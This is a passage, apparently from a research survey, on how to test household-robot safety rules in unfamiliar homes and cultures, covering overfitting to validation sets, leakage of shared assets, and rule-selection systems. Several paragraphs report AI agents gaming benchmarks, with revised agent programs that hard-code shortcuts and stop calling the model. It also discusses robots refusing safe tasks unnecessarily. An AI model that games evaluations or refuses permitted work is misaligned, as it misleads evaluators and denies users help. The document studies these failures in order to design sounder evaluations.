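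Their simulations are more informative about written rules. The simulations consisted of 60 trials, half of them dangerous, in a warehouse, a hospital and an outdoor residential area. One version of the system used rules that a language model wrote before deployment, without seeing the surroundings.

| Source of the rules | Dangerous tasks prevented | Safe tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Correct rules supplied in advance | 96.6% | 100% |
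| CORE, from camera images during the task | 93.3% | 96.6% |
| Language model, before deployment | 16.6% | 93.3% |
| None, obstacle avoidance only | 0% | 100% |

The rules written before deployment prevented 5 of the 30 dangerous tasks. They were generic instructions, such as to avoid anything that signals a hazard, and worked only in obvious cases. With correct rules, the system prevented 29, so most of the failures came from the rules rather than from perception or control.

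Ravichandran and colleagues' study is one of the few that test a written rule set in places its author never saw, and the result supports the critics. But the study did not score the same rules in places their author knew, so nobody can calculate a drop in coverage. The rules may have been poor everywhere, and someone who had worked in a hospital might have written better ones.

### When unseen homes become familiar

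Testing in unseen homes can still give an inflated score if developers keep reusing the same homes. Kim, Padmakumar and colleagues (2022) reported an early example in *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets*. They used ALFRED, a benchmark in which a simulated agent follows instructions such as putting a chilled pan on the counter. It measures task success and involves no safety rules. Developers train an agent in one group of rooms, compare designs in a second group, the unseen validation rooms, and then submit the best design for a private test in a third group, at most once a week.

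| Agent | Success in unseen validation rooms | Success in unseen test rooms |
|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues' model | 13.8% | 8.57% |
| ABP, a rival | 12.55% | 15.43% |
| LWIT, a rival | 9.70% | 8.37% |

The new model beat both rivals, ABP and LWIT, in the validation rooms, but in the test rooms it did much worse than ABP and about as well as LWIT. Kim and colleagues suspect that their design choices had come to fit the validation rooms, which they had used to choose the variant of the model, the number of layers and the length of training. The model was not trained on those rooms, but each choice favoured whatever happened to work in them.

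Luck probably played a part as well. Success varied by about three points between training runs that differed only in their random starting values, more than the model's lead over ABP in the validation rooms. Picking the best of several noisy scores also inflates the result.

The same can happen to people revising rules. Suppose an author drafts ten rule sets, each of which would cover 60% of hazards across all homes, and scores them on the same 20 hazards in one home. If the scores vary independently, the best of the ten will average about 76%. If the author keeps that rule set, it will cover about 60% of hazards in the next home, and the apparent 16-point drop will come entirely from having selected the highest score.

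Authors who write a new rule for each missed hazard can also fit the rules too closely to one home. After the accident with the pitcher, an author might tell the robot to unplug a lamp and coil its cord before moving it. That rule would not prevent an accident in another home where the lamp and the pitcher stand on the same table runner, and the robot pulls the pitcher over by sliding the lamp.

Repeated use doesn't always do this much damage. Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026), in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit*, note that machine-learning researchers have reused benchmarks for years and that their improvements have mostly carried over to fresh tests. They studied AI agents that developed models while seeing only validation scores. Other agents could largely reproduce the results from a prompt of 32 tokens (word fragments), which leaves little room for details peculiar to the validation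 data. But when agents could see the validation data and had orders to maximise the score at all costs, 38 of 102 saved models did more than 10% better on the validation data than on data kept back. A rule author who reads every missed hazard is closer to the position of these agents than to that of agents who saw only scores.

Household tests are also much smaller. Bertran and colleagues use a standard bound that can be applied to rule sets. If an author chooses among *M* rule sets fixed in advance and scores them on *n* independently drawn hazards, then with probability 1 − δ every score is within this distance of the true coverage:

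`√( ln(2M/δ) / (2n) )`

For ten rule sets and 95% confidence, the distance is 2.4 points with 5,000 hazards, which is the size of several of their validation sets, and 39 points with 20 hazards.

Ding, Lu and colleagues (2026) provide the closest recent evidence on revising rules in *Harness-Delta Attribution*, a study of software that reads an AI agent's failures and then rewrites its prompts, tools and code. On simulated household tasks, one such method brought all five models tested to 100% success on the tasks used for revision. After switching off the shortcuts they could find and scoring the agents again, the researchers attributed 98% of the improvement to patterns specific to the benchmark. One revised program had grown from 66 lines to 503, included a table of likely places for 47 objects, and no longer called the language model.

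A different method made limited edits to a document of written instructions. For the one model tested with both methods on these tasks, shortcuts accounted for 44% of the gain with this method, compared with 93% with the other. This is somewhat encouraging for people who revise plain-language rules, but it is a single case about finishing chores, not avoiding hazards.

Held-out tasks did not reliably expose the shortcuts. Only one of the five models did worse on these tasks than before revision, probably because the tasks came from the same benchmark, where the shortcuts still worked. Held-out homes that share objects or rooms with familiar homes could hide the same problem. Ding and colleagues also found that checking validation scores during revision was not enough to prevent the problem.

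Drawing new test cases of the same kind may not help either. In *What Are We Actually Benchmarking in Robot Manipulation?*, Jiang, Tan and colleagues (2026) re-tested models that control robot arms. One benchmark counts how many tasks out of five a model completes in a row. New task sequences from the official generator changed the average by at most 0.11, but letting the blocks start anywhere within the range used in training cut one model's average from 4.17 to 3.14. The models had fitted the test's narrow conditions rather than its particular cases. On another benchmark, two high-scoring models did much worse when the block they had to stack onto stood on another block instead of on the table. As with the lamp, the objects were familiar and only the relation between them was new.

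### More capable models and unfinished tasks

Better models may solve much of this without better rules. A robot that understands cords would free the pitcher even if nobody had written a rule about cords. Tsai and colleagues agree that better perception, memory, prediction and control are necessary, but they argue that every robot will still reach the limit of what it can do, where finishing the task and staying safe become different goals. A robot that cannot deliver a hot drink may still be able to put it down away from people or ask for help. They call this safe non-completion and want evaluators to count it as a success for protection, even though the task has failed.

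Refusing or stopping does not always prevent harm. In one cited experiment, a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds, but the water tilted by 22.3 degrees and spilled. When the controller accounted for the liquid's movement, stopping took 0.87 seconds and the water tilted by 5.3 degrees. A rule to stop as fast as possible when someone steps into the robot's path could therefore work when the robot carries an empty cup, but make it spill hot coffee on the person when the cup is full.

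This is a good argument for scoring safety separately from task success, but it doesn't show that more capable models will keep failing, and the evidence on that is mixed. In Yang and colleagues' tests with hazardous relations, GPT-5.4 completed the most tasks overall and the most tasks safely, as the objection predicts. Only about 55% of the tasks it completed were safe, but newer models may do better. Training can also help, since a guard model that Liu and colleagues trained on hazardous layouts was almost as effective on types of scene left out of its training.

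Many current scores don't distinguish a task safely left unfinished from one that ended in harm. Yang and colleagues' main safety score counts an unfinished task as a failure even if nothing went wrong, so a robot that sets the drink down safely scores the same as one that spills it. But if the score ignored task completion, a robot that refused every task would score well.

Tsai and colleagues therefore want evaluators to distinguish safe non-completion from both unsafe failure and unnecessary refusal. Paired scenes make this easier. Leaving the lamp alone is an unnecessary refusal when the cord hangs free, but a good result when the cord is caught and the robot can't free it. *Grounding Object-to-Object Hazard Reasoning into 3D Risk Fields for Task-Conditioned Safety* (2026) includes scenes where a different object or position removes the hazard, so a robot that still holds back is being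 overprotective.

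## The view that rules must be fitted to each home and culture

Sermanet and colleagues produced some of the best evidence that general rules carry over, but they decline to recommend a single rule set because "rules require customization to different legal, cultural and administrative contexts". For example, a factory might want its robots to freeze whenever people are around, while a hospital may need robots that work next to people. They treat a generated rule set as a starting point that people in each place should review, then add to or cut.

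Taken further, this argument implies that a fixed rule set has no single coverage figure. Coverage depends on both the rule set and the home, so "80% coverage" means little unless the evaluator says which homes it refers to. An evaluator can still average over many homes, but the average changes with the choice of homes and may not describe any of them well.

Local differences can change both the number of hazards the rules match and the number listed. If a home has a charcoal stove and no rule applies to charcoal, the number of matched hazards falls, and a longer rule set would fix that. People can also disagree about which hazards belong on the list. In one of Sermanet and colleagues' live demonstrations, the model objected to cutting an egg because its rules prohibited harming living things. The researchers don't count this as a failure, because some people think it is wrong to use animals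 for food. They conclude that people should amend the rules to suit the values of the group concerned. A longer rule set can't settle this disagreement, because a rule about eggs that suits one household will be wrong for another.

Homes differ in which equipment injures people, what everyday objects look like, and what residents find acceptable. Researchers have examined all three differences, mostly in studies that did not involve robots.

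### Different equipment and different injuries

Hospitals in 17 countries had reported burns to a World Health Organization registry by early 2021. Puthumana, Ngaage and colleagues (2021), in *Risk factors for cooking-related burn injuries in children, WHO Global Burn Registry*, analysed the registry's 974 cases in which cooking had burned a child or teenager.

| Cooking fuel | Patients | Deaths | Share who died |
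|---|---|---|---|
| Liquefied petroleum gas | 293 | 13 | 4.4% |
| Natural gas | 259 | 32 | 12.4% |
| Charcoal | 177 | 20 | 11.3% |
| Wood | 101 | 9 | 8.9% |
| Electricity | 85 | 0 | 0% |
| Kerosene | 50 | 8 | 16.0% |
| Unspecified | 9 | 1 | 11.1% |

Charcoal, wood and kerosene account for a third of the cases. Someone writing rules in a home with an electric hob would probably not think of them, and some general rules would fit them badly. For instance, the logic template that requires a robot to switch off every fire source eventually doesn't work for embers, which have no switch and need a separate rule.

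The registry can't show how much more common these burns are in poorer countries. Hospitals report voluntarily, and only 69 of the 974 cases came from high-income countries, 65 of them from Russia.

Kerosene also poisons children who drink it. According to *Kerosene Oil Poisoning among Children in Rural Sri Lanka*, it is still the most common childhood poison in many South Asian and African countries, while richer countries have largely eliminated these poisonings. In *Pattern and risk factors for childhood injuries in Dar es Salaam, Tanzania*, kerosene made up 46.7% of the poisons reported. A robot that puts a bottle of kerosene on a low shelf while tidying creates a hazard that a rule about bleach and detergent would miss.

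The height of the stove may matter too. In *Perceptions and Experiences of Caregivers on Child Injuries*, caregivers in central India said they had to cook on the floor because of their stoves, and they considered this a major cause of burns. One child slipped and fell onto a hot frying pan, which a rule to keep pans away from the edge of the counter would not have prevented. However, *Prevalence, risk factors and perceptions of caregivers on burns among children*, a study in a Kampala slum, found no significant difference in burns between homes with and without a raised cooking place, so a visible difference in equipment doesn't always lead to a difference in injuries.

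Even a rule that treats any certified appliance as safe may work better in one country than in another, because certification doesn't mean the same thing everywhere. In *Household related predictors of burn injuries in an Iranian population*, people whose samovar (a heated urn for making tea) lacked the national standards mark had 1.9 times the odds of a burn. But in South Africa, even government-certified kerosene stoves are a major cause of severe burns, according to research reviewed in *Socio-structural determinants of burn injuries in Africa*.

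Country-level rules could still be too coarse. Jayaram, Navindi and colleagues (2026), in *A Mixed-methods Photographic Analysis of Cookstove Arrangements*, assessed photographs of 412 household stoves in Nepal. In slums, 79.8% of households used bottled gas. In rural areas, the largest group (30.2%) cooked on open fires, three stones or traditional mud stoves, and another 26.8% had "improved" mud stoves. Some gas stoves had improvised tubing or regulators without an automatic shut-off. A rule to check the gas connection would therefore be valuable in many slum homes, but it would be useless for a mud stove.

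The injury questions in Sermanet and colleagues' test come from a much narrower range of homes. They draw on reports from roughly 100 emergency departments, which represent more than 5,000 hospitals, according to *Infant burn injuries related to water heating for powdered infant formula preparation*, but all are in the United States and its territories. The surveillance system that collects the reports records injuries involving consumer products. Thakkar, Klingele and colleagues (2026) used it to study fire pits and fireplaces in *Incidence of Firepit and Fireplace Related Burn Injuries in the United States*, but the system presumably contains few accidents with three-stone fires. The accuracy figures given earlier for these questions therefore measure how well a model judges American accidents.

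### Familiar jobs, unfamiliar objects

A rule that suits a home can still fail there if the robot doesn't recognise an object. DeVries, Misra and colleagues (2019), in *Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?*, tested six image-recognition systems on photographs of household items from 264 homes in 54 countries. They counted a system as right if any of its top five guesses matched the item. Accuracy was about 10 percentage points lower for homes with a monthly income under $50 than for homes with one above $3,500, and 15 to 20 points lower in Somalia and Burkina Faso than in the United States.

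In one example, all six systems labelled soap from a home in Nepal as food. A robot that made this mistake could put the soap away with the bread, and a rule to keep cleaning products apart from food wouldn't stop it. The rule's wording would still cover the hazard, so an evaluator who corrected the labels first would find no drop in coverage.

A follow-up, *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies* (2023), examined what makes objects of the same kind look different. Kitchen sinks in low-income and high-income homes differed most in shape, pose and background. Radios differed in colour, shape and subcategory. More varied training pictures may be enough to handle an unfamiliar background, but an object from a different subcategory can have its own hazards.

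Nwatu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Culture Affordance Atlas*, tried describing objects by what people use them for, replacing labels such as "bed" with descriptions such as "object that provides a place to sleep". They used a larger collection from the same photography project, with 38,479 images from 63 countries, in which a straw mat could be labelled "bed" and a clay pot "refrigerator". On average, about 38% of the images under a topic showed an object that did not match its label. The researchers compared the labels with the descriptions using CLIP, a model that scores how well words fit a picture. The descriptions reduced the gap between high-income and low-income homes by a median of six percentage points.

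This helps supporters of general rules, who also want labels that don't depend on an object's name, but an object's function doesn't reliably show whether it is dangerous. A clay pot and a refrigerator can both keep food cool, but only the refrigerator has a mains cable. A rule to keep water away from refrigerators makes no sense for a clay pot that cools by evaporation. Safety rules need labels such as "electrical", "hot" and "flammable", which Nwatu and colleagues did not test.

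One object can also have several uses. Their collection includes charcoal for cooking in Togo and charcoal for cleaning teeth in Malawi, and a robot that tags charcoal only as fuel might refuse to bring it to someone who wants to clean their teeth. Many rare objects are missing from image collections. Of the 100 least frequent objects in the atlas, such as the calabash, the widely used COCO collection has categories for two and ImageNet for eight. Thirty-four appear in none of the seven collections that Nwatu and colleagues checked.

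Newer models probably do better. The 2019 systems are long out of date, CLIP dates from 2021, and a current vision-language model can describe an object that has no category. These studies don't show how large the gap is today, though the reasons for it still apply.

### Different ideas of what is acceptable

In *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots*, Bruno, Chong and colleagues (2017) say that whether any part of the house is off limits to the robot depends on the person's values, beliefs and customs. Such limits can conflict directly with physical safety. For example, a rule might require a robot to check every room for heaters before the household goes to bed, while the residents don't want it in a bedroom or a prayer room.

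Bruno and colleagues also describe a scenario, by specialists in cross-cultural nursing, in which a robot helps a 75-year-old Japanese woman. The robot avoids direct questions, mentions that a video call is possible and watches her face for a reaction. In many safety designs, an uncertain robot asks the user, so a robot that avoided direct questions would need another way to get a clear answer. The experiments Bruno and colleagues review suggest that such adjustments matter to people. For example, participants from the United States and China trusted a robot more when it followed the norms of their own culture. But a robot that follows these norms can still be unsafe, for example if it leaves the gas on.

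More recent work has the same limitation. *Human-Centered Reflections on Care Robots* (2026) measured acceptance by asking caregivers in the United States, Mexico and Chile to judge four kinds of care robot. *Multimodal Cultural Safety* (2025) pairs everyday photographs with norms from a particular country or region and tests whether general-purpose models follow them. It doesn't involve a robot or a rule set. *RobotValues* (2026) covers household decisions in which human values conflict, and connects only 27% of its 59,612 possible robot actions with safety.

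No published study appears to have scored one written robot rule set in homes from different cultures. The evidence shows that equipment, appearance and norms vary, so the rules would probably cover fewer hazards in an unfamiliar culture, but nobody has measured how many fewer. A test would apply one rule set in homes in several countries and have residents help list the hazards, because outsiders may overlook some. Liang, Babel and colleagues (2026), whose 42 years of combined experience come from North America and Europe, tell researchers in *A Checklist for Deploying Robots in Public* to visit a site in person before using a robot there.

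People in the same home can need different rules too. *PReMind* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tests assistants that see a hazard in a picture and can search a memory for facts about the people shown, such as allergies, illnesses or difficulty moving. The right response depends on both the hazard and those facts. Someone who has fallen may need different help if they have a heart condition, which the picture won't show. The memory also holds different facts about similar-looking people, so an assistant can recognise the danger and still respond to the wrong person's needs.

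A small model handled both the hazard and the personal fact correctly in 12.9% of such cases, and in 28.6% after Oh and colleagues trained it for the task. They tested a trained assistant, not a written rule set, but a written rule about one child's nut allergy would have the same problem because the robot has to know which child is at the table.

### Ways of fitting rules to a home

The simplest method is to write the household's rules into the robot's prompt. *LUDIUS* (2026), a test of robots' everyday social behaviour, does this and also checks whether models read the rules, since a robot that follows a familiar rule might just be following custom. For 11 episodes, it reverses the relevant household rules and the scoring criteria, then re-runs models that succeeded under the original rules. In some cases the models adjusted to the reversed rule. A model can therefore follow local instructions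 that go against custom, but 11 episodes are too few to show how reliably it does so.

However, a new household may not want to write a rule book. In *The CARESSES EU-Japan project* (2017), the researchers behind the Japanese scenario propose starting with what is typical of the person's cultural group and then correcting it as the robot learns individual preferences. A wrong first guess matters more for safety rules than for greetings, because the robot could cause harm before anyone corrects it.

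Another option is to keep one large collection of rules and choose the ones that apply to each scene. Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Generalizable Approach to Safety-Aware Robotic Behavior Planning*, built such a system for robots working at a table. They call the collection a "constraint space", and its rules are in plain language. The system chooses among them in four steps:

1. The model GPT-5.5 describes the camera image in words, and the system adds the description to the task.
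2. A text encoder converts the result into a list of 1,024 numbers, and does the same for each rule.
3. One small neural network turns each rule's numbers into a point, and another turns the task and scene into a boundary between points.
4. The system gives the planner every rule on the positive side of the boundary.

The position of a rule relative to the boundary is

`d = (w · x + b) / ‖w‖`

where *x* is the rule's point, and *w* and *b* define the boundary for this task and scene. The rule applies if *d* is above zero. A new scene moves the boundary but leaves the rules where they are, so the system can select a rule about liquids near electronics when there is a laptop on the table and drop it when there isn't.

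Wu and colleagues trained the selector on 50 scenes from homes, kitchens, offices and laboratories, where people had marked which rules applied. They then tested it on 150 cases, with three versions of the task in each of 50 newly constructed scenes. The selector chose from 93 candidate rules. For comparison, they ranked the same rules by how closely their text resembled the task and scene. This method returned as many rules as the trained selector in each case, so neither method could score better just by returning more rules.

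| Method | Applicable rules found (recall) | Selected rules that applied (precision) | Cases with exactly the right rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text similarity | 24.32% | 26.11% | 0% |
| Trained selector | 37.48% | 40.23% | 2.67% |

The trained selector was clearly better, which supports the idea that a rule's relevance depends on the scene and not just on shared words. It still performed poorly, missing on average more than six in ten of the rules that applied and choosing exactly the right set in only four of the 150 cases.

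These percentages measure whether the system picked the right rules from its collection, not how many hazards the rules cover. A hazard for which the collection has no rule may therefore not count as a miss. Wu and colleagues also give no score for the 50 training scenes, so readers cannot tell how much of the low recall comes from distribution shift.

The test is also less independent of the training data than its 50 new scenes suggest. Wu and colleagues used different collections of rules for training and testing, but they say the test collection may contain some of the training rules. If it does, the selector was trained on people's labels of when some of the test rules applied. Scoring repeated and new rules separately would show how much the overlap raised the selector's score.

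A robot may not need a selector for 93 short rules. All of them could fit in a current model's prompt, and Sermanet and colleagues put a far longer rule set in one. Wu and colleagues do not compare their selector with the simpler approach of including every rule in the prompt.

They also built an inspector, a model that checks each plan and writes any rules it flags as missing. After training on other scenes, the best version judged 97.7% of 390 plans correctly across 30 unseen scenes and supplied 98.1% of the missing rules. The score for missing rules is far higher than 37.48%, but it has no penalty for unnecessary rules. The inspector's complete correction matched the expected answer in only 67.1% of the failed plans it caught.

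In a final experiment, the selector and the inspector started with no training on the scenes and worked through the original 50 in five groups of ten. After each group, the system used the inspector's corrections to retrain both models and add new rules. The last column counts plans that passed inspection and that a person then confirmed were safe and complete.

| Scenes already learned from | Recall | Precision | Safe and complete plans |
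|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 3 of 10 |
| 10 | 20.51% | 53.33% | 4 of 10 |
| 20 | 46.15% | 40.00% | 2 of 10 |
| 30 | 43.59% | 48.57% | 2 of 10 |
| 40 | 23.08% | 60.00% | 5 of 10 |

The system clearly improved on its starting point, when it selected no rules, but steady learning after that is much harder to see. The percentages are consistent with 39 applicable rules in every group. If so, the system selected 15, 45, 35 and 15 rules after it began learning, of which 8, 18, 17 and 9 were correct. Recall therefore rose and fell with the number of rules selected. After 40 scenes, 9 of the 15 selected rules were correct, compared with 8 of 15 after 10 scenes.

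Wu and colleagues attribute the uneven results to differences in difficulty between the groups. They could have checked this by running the same scenes on a copy of the system that never learned. The gain in successful plans, from three to five out of ten, is too small to tell whether they are right.

This kind of learning may also be unsuited to local customs. GPT-5.5 describes the scene, plans the task and reviews the inspector's corrections, and no resident takes part. If it has no information that a family keeps kerosene in a drinks bottle, it could miss the hazard at all three steps. The system requests human help only after three plans in a row fail inspection.

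*RoboSafe* adapts by adding examples to a memory. It starts with eight examples from the SafeAgentBench household tasks, each with an explanation of the danger and a check that runs as code. Before an action, the system finds the three most similar examples and uses them to write a new check for the current scene. It saves the new check for later use if the code runs without errors.

On average, RoboSafe refused 89.89% of tasks with hazards in the immediate scene and gave the right reason. AgentSpec, which relies on fixed rules, did so for 25.33%. The agents completed 89.00% of safe tasks with RoboSafe and 91.22% with AgentSpec, so the improvement did not come from refusing everything. But these results don't show that the growing memory helped, because the researchers did not compare it with a memory that stayed at eight examples. Much of the advantage could come from the vision-language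 model that writes the checks. The researchers also did not test the system across homes or cultures.

The condition for saving a check is also weak, because code can run without errors and still implement a bad rule. If a system like this wrongly classified every clay pot as fragile and hot, it could save that rule and reuse it the next day.

### Scoring a home before learning from it

As with the warming tray, a home no longer counts as held out once its hazards have shaped the rules, even if the robot made the changes itself. An evaluator can avoid this by scoring the rules in each new home before updating them. In this invented example, a robot visits four homes in turn. The first column of results is for a copy of the original rules that nobody updates.

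| Home | Original rules | Updated rules, on arrival | Updated rules, after fitting |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 40% | 90% |
| Second | 45% | 50% | 85% |
| Third | 45% | 45% | 95% |
| Fourth | 50% | 65% | 90% |
| Average | 45% | 50% | 90% |

The 50% average is the fair estimate of the rules' coverage when the robot first enters an unfamiliar home. The difference between 45% and 50% shows how much earlier homes helped with later ones. Without the copy of the original rules, an evaluator might attribute the whole rise from 40% to 65% to learning, even though the fourth home was also easier.

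A supporter of local rules could object that a family gets 90% coverage once the robot has adapted to the home. That might be true, but the evaluator would have to show it with hazards that were not used to fit the rules. For example, the robot could learn during its first week, and the evaluator could score hazards that appear in the second. This would measure protection in a familiar home, which is useful to a buyer, as is the figure for held-out homes.

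Researchers have to score a system on a whole home before it learns from any scene in that home. Wu and colleagues correctly scored each group of ten scenes before the system learned from it. But they don't report keeping scenes from the same room together, so an early scene could have taught the system about a table that appeared again later.

### Hazards that most homes share

Supporters of general rules can reply that people get hurt in much the same ways even when their stoves differ. In the registry that Puthumana and colleagues analysed, accidental contact such as a fall or a spill caused 74.8% of the cooking burns. In the Dar es Salaam study, hot food and hot water together caused 85% of the burns. According to *Comparing Peak Burn Injury Times and Characteristics in Australia and New Zealand*, burns in richer countries also cluster around cooking, and scalds are the most common kind.

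*Physical injuries and burns among refugees in Lebanon* supports the case for general rules, because the households cooked in different ways but neither the method nor the place of cooking had a significant link with burns. About 78% used propane and the rest an open flame. Boiling liquid caused half of the burns, which were more common in households that couldn't keep children away from the cooking area (25.6%) than in the others (14.9%). A rule to keep hot liquids away from small children would be useful in all these homes without being adapted. In Nepal, Jayaram and colleagues found something combustible within three feet of the stove in 51.5% of homes, a hazard that general fire rules address.

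These injuries happened without a robot, so they are only a rough guide to the hazards a robot would create. Still, they make it unlikely that a well-written general rule set would cover almost none of the hazards in an unfamiliar culture.

The less common burns are deadlier, though. Explosions and fires in the cooking area caused 9% of the cases in the registry but 28% of the deaths. Puthumana and colleagues think these accidents are probably linked to the fuel, and fuel hazards depend most on local equipment. A rule set about spills and hot pans could therefore have high coverage but miss many of the hazards most likely to kill someone.

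The reply also doesn't cover allergies, private rooms or disagreements about eggs. A developer could keep a shared set of rules for physical hazards and let each household add its own, as Sermanet and colleagues suggest. An evaluator could then score the shared rules in each new home, first alone and then with the household's additions, using hazards the residents did not have in mind when they wrote their rules.

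## How held-out homes are chosen and how shared assets leak

An evaluator has to decide what makes a home new before testing the rules in it. A simulated flat can have an unfamiliar floor plan but contain the same stove, kettle and space heater as the flats whose hazards shaped the rules. A high score there shows that the rules cover hazards from familiar objects in a new arrangement, which is much weaker evidence than a high score in a kitchen with unfamiliar objects.

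Evaluators can divide their data at six levels. The table lists them from weakest to strongest, and each level includes the separations above it.

| What the evaluator keeps apart | What both sides may still share | Claim that a high score supports |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard instances | Homes, objects and authors | The rules cover further hazards in the same homes |
| Homes | Floor plans and objects | The rules cover other homes built from the same parts |
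| Floor plans | Objects | The rules cover familiar objects in differently shaped rooms |
| Object instances | Types of object | The rules cover other versions of familiar appliances and furniture |
| Object categories | The source of the homes and the author of the hazards | The rules cover types of object their author did not have in view |
| Sources or authors | General knowledge about homes | The rules cover hazards that somebody else found in homes that somebody else furnished |

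The level that matters most depends on whether the evaluator is testing a written rule set or a guard model. A rule about stoves applies to every stove, so a new model of stove mainly tests whether the robot recognises it. Properly testing the rule's wording requires a new category, such as the warming tray. A guard model learns from examples and may have memorised how one stove looks, so even a new stove is a fair test for it.

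Many studies separate training from test data in one respect but not in others. In *Towards Embodied Air-Ground Cooperative Object Search*, Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a simulated drone and ground robot search a city for a parked vehicle. They trained the system on five city maps and tested it on a sixth, but the vehicles in every search came from the same catalogue of 34 models in 159 appearances. Training raised the success rate in the new city from 37.67% to 57.00%. Some of that gain could come from knowing the vehicles and some from searching better, and a test that reuses the training objects in a new place can't show how much came from each.

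### New walls, new objects and new categories

*RoboTHOR* (Deitke, Han and colleagues, 2020), an early robotics platform, included 89 simulated apartments in which robots had to find objects such as mugs and laptops. Of these, 75 were for training and validation, four for development tests and ten for the final test. No wall layout or individual object appeared in more than one group. The three groups had 15, two and five layouts respectively, and their objects came from a library of 731.

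Apartments with the same walls still differed a good deal, because a bedroom in one could be an office in another. For many household hazards, changing a room's use matters more than moving a wall. A space heater is more dangerous near a bed with loose blankets than near a desk, while a dirty plate is a hazard in any floor plan. Homes with new walls mainly test whether the rules cover hazards that depend on space, such as a cord across a narrow doorway.

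RoboTHOR did not hold out object categories. All 14 types of object that robots had to find were in every apartment, so a robot tested on an unfamiliar mug had already trained with other mugs. Most of the real furniture and objects also came from one source, IKEA. The strict separation did not extend to the 15 validation apartments, which drew on the same pool of layouts and objects as the 60 training apartments. A validation score would therefore be weaker evidence than a final test score, even if no developer had used it to tune a design.

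Hickok (2026), in *SO-101 Bench*, added new categories in a test of models that control a small robot arm. The benchmark has 138 household objects:

- 48 objects that appear in the training data
- 43 new objects from familiar classes, such as a different bowl or pen
- 47 objects from classes that the training data do not contain

Hickok keeps 37 of the 47 objects in new classes private, so developers can't train on or design around them. But outsiders can't check a private test for duplicates or mistakes.

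An evaluator could use this three-way division and report coverage for each group. If the safety rules cover hazards involving new kettles but miss those involving warming trays, their wording is probably too narrow. If coverage measured during a task falls even with new kettles, the evaluator should check the robot's perception before rewriting the rules.

The arm's surroundings were less novel than its objects, since 18 of the benchmark's 22 background environments also appear in training. Hickok made all the objects with the same image-to-3D software, so the benchmark doesn't separate them by source. Every simulated object is rigid, so a home built from this library could contain a desk lamp and a glass pitcher, but not a loose cord looped around the pitcher's handle. If the rules miss that hazard, no way of dividing the library would reveal the gap.

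Separation by source or author is the hardest to arrange. Sermanet and colleagues came fairly close with their questions based on hospital injury reports. In a stricter test, a safety inspector who had not read the rules would list the hazards in homes that the rule author had never visited.

### Why a random split shares almost every asset

The simplest approach is to put all the hazards in one list and divide it at random. Suppose each asset appears in ten hazards, and the evaluator gives 80% of the hazards to the rule author and keeps 20% for the test. Take a test hazard that involves a particular space heater. The heater appears in nine other hazards, and it is new to the author only if all nine are also in the test set. The probability of that is

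`0.2⁹ = 0.000000512`

or about one in two million.

More generally, if a share *p* of the hazards goes to the rule author and an asset appears in *k* hazards, the chance that a test hazard's asset is new is

`(1 − p)^(k − 1)`

| Hazards per asset | Chance the asset is new, 80% for rule writing | Chance the asset is new, 10% for rule writing |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 90% |
| 3 | 4% | 81% |
| 5 | 0.16% | 66% |
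| 10 | 0.00005% | 39% |

The last column fits the AgentSpec experiment, in which a language model wrote rules after seeing 25 of 250 scenarios. Showing the model so few examples reduces the overlap, but if each object appeared in ten scenarios, an object in a test scenario would still have a 61% chance of appearing among the 25 examples. Most hazards also involve several assets. If a hazard involves a tray, some napkins and a room, each used in ten scenarios and assigned independently, the chance that all three are absent from the 25 examples is about 6%.

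A held-out home can still share most of its assets with the rule-writing homes if all the homes come from one library. For example, if each home takes 50 assets at random from a library of 500, an asset in the test home has a 90% chance of being absent from any one rule-writing home. With 20 rule-writing homes, the chance that it is absent from all of them is 0.9²⁰, or 12%. About six of the test home's assets would then be new, and the rule author would have already seen the other 44.

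### Homes and assets as a graph

A graph makes these links easier to see. The evaluator writes down every home and every asset and draws a line between a home and each asset in it. Here is a small example, leaving out assets that appear in only one home:

```
Home A — red kettle — Home B — desk lamp — Home C

Home D — oak table — Home E
```

Homes A and C share no assets, but B shares a kettle with A and a lamp with C. If A goes to the rule author and C goes into the test, an asset will appear on both sides wherever B goes. The evaluator has to drop B or keep all three homes together. Homes D and E form a separate group, so they could serve as the held-out homes.

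If all five homes contain the same white mug, the graph becomes one connected piece, and moving any home to the other side of the split also moves an asset that the remaining homes contain. Dropping a few homes no longer helps. In a collection built from the 500-asset library, two randomly chosen homes have about a 0.4% chance of sharing no assets.

The evaluator can prevent this leak by dividing the asset library before building any homes. They might set aside 100 of the 500 assets for the held-out homes and use the other 400 for the rule-writing homes. To test new categories, they would put all the kettles on one side of the split and all the warming trays on the other. If the homes already exist, replacing the shared assets may be enough. In the small example, replacing Home B's kettle with a different one would remove its link with Home A.

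Dividing the library separates held-out homes from rule-writing homes, but a small reserve will make the held-out homes resemble one another. If each takes 50 assets from a reserve of only 100, any two will share about 25. The reserve should therefore be much larger than a single home needs.

Some links matter more than others. A wall texture that appears in every home gives someone writing a plain-language rule no information about hazards, so the evaluator can reasonably leave it out of the graph. The same texture might matter for a guard model if most of the training pictures with that texture also showed a fire hazard. The evaluator should decide which links to ignore before seeing any scores, and should publish the list.

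Generating new scenes automatically makes it pointless to memorise a fixed set of scenes, but new scenes built from old assets are still connected to the old ones. X Square Robot's *X2Real Technical Report* (2026) describes a simulated test for robot-control models. The company records its training demonstrations in a virtual green-screen booth and tests the models in other settings, with random changes to features such as scenery, objects and instructions. The company warns that developers could otherwise raise their scores by fixing the random seeds or memorising scenes. The best of four models succeeded in 53.9% of trials under familiar conditions and 34.3% under changed ones.

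Real homes share assets too. Millions of households own the same lamp, so a test with no familiar products would be harder for a robot than moving into an ordinary new home. For this reason, the strictest split shouldn't be treated as the only correct one. The evaluator can use ordinary held-out homes and report hazards separately according to whether their assets are familiar.

| Hazards in the held-out homes | Total | Matched by a rule | Coverage |
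|---|---|---|---|
| All assets familiar to the rule author | 60 | 48 | 80% |
| At least one unfamiliar asset | 40 | 18 | 45% |
| All | 100 | 66 | 66% |

If the rules covered 82% of hazards in the rule-writing homes, coverage drops 16 percentage points overall, to 66%. It drops two points for hazards with familiar assets and 37 points, to 45%, for the others. The 66% figure is useful to a buyer whose home has a similar mix of products, while the 45% figure is a better guide for a home full of things the rule author never saw.

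### Leaks through the people and models that write rules

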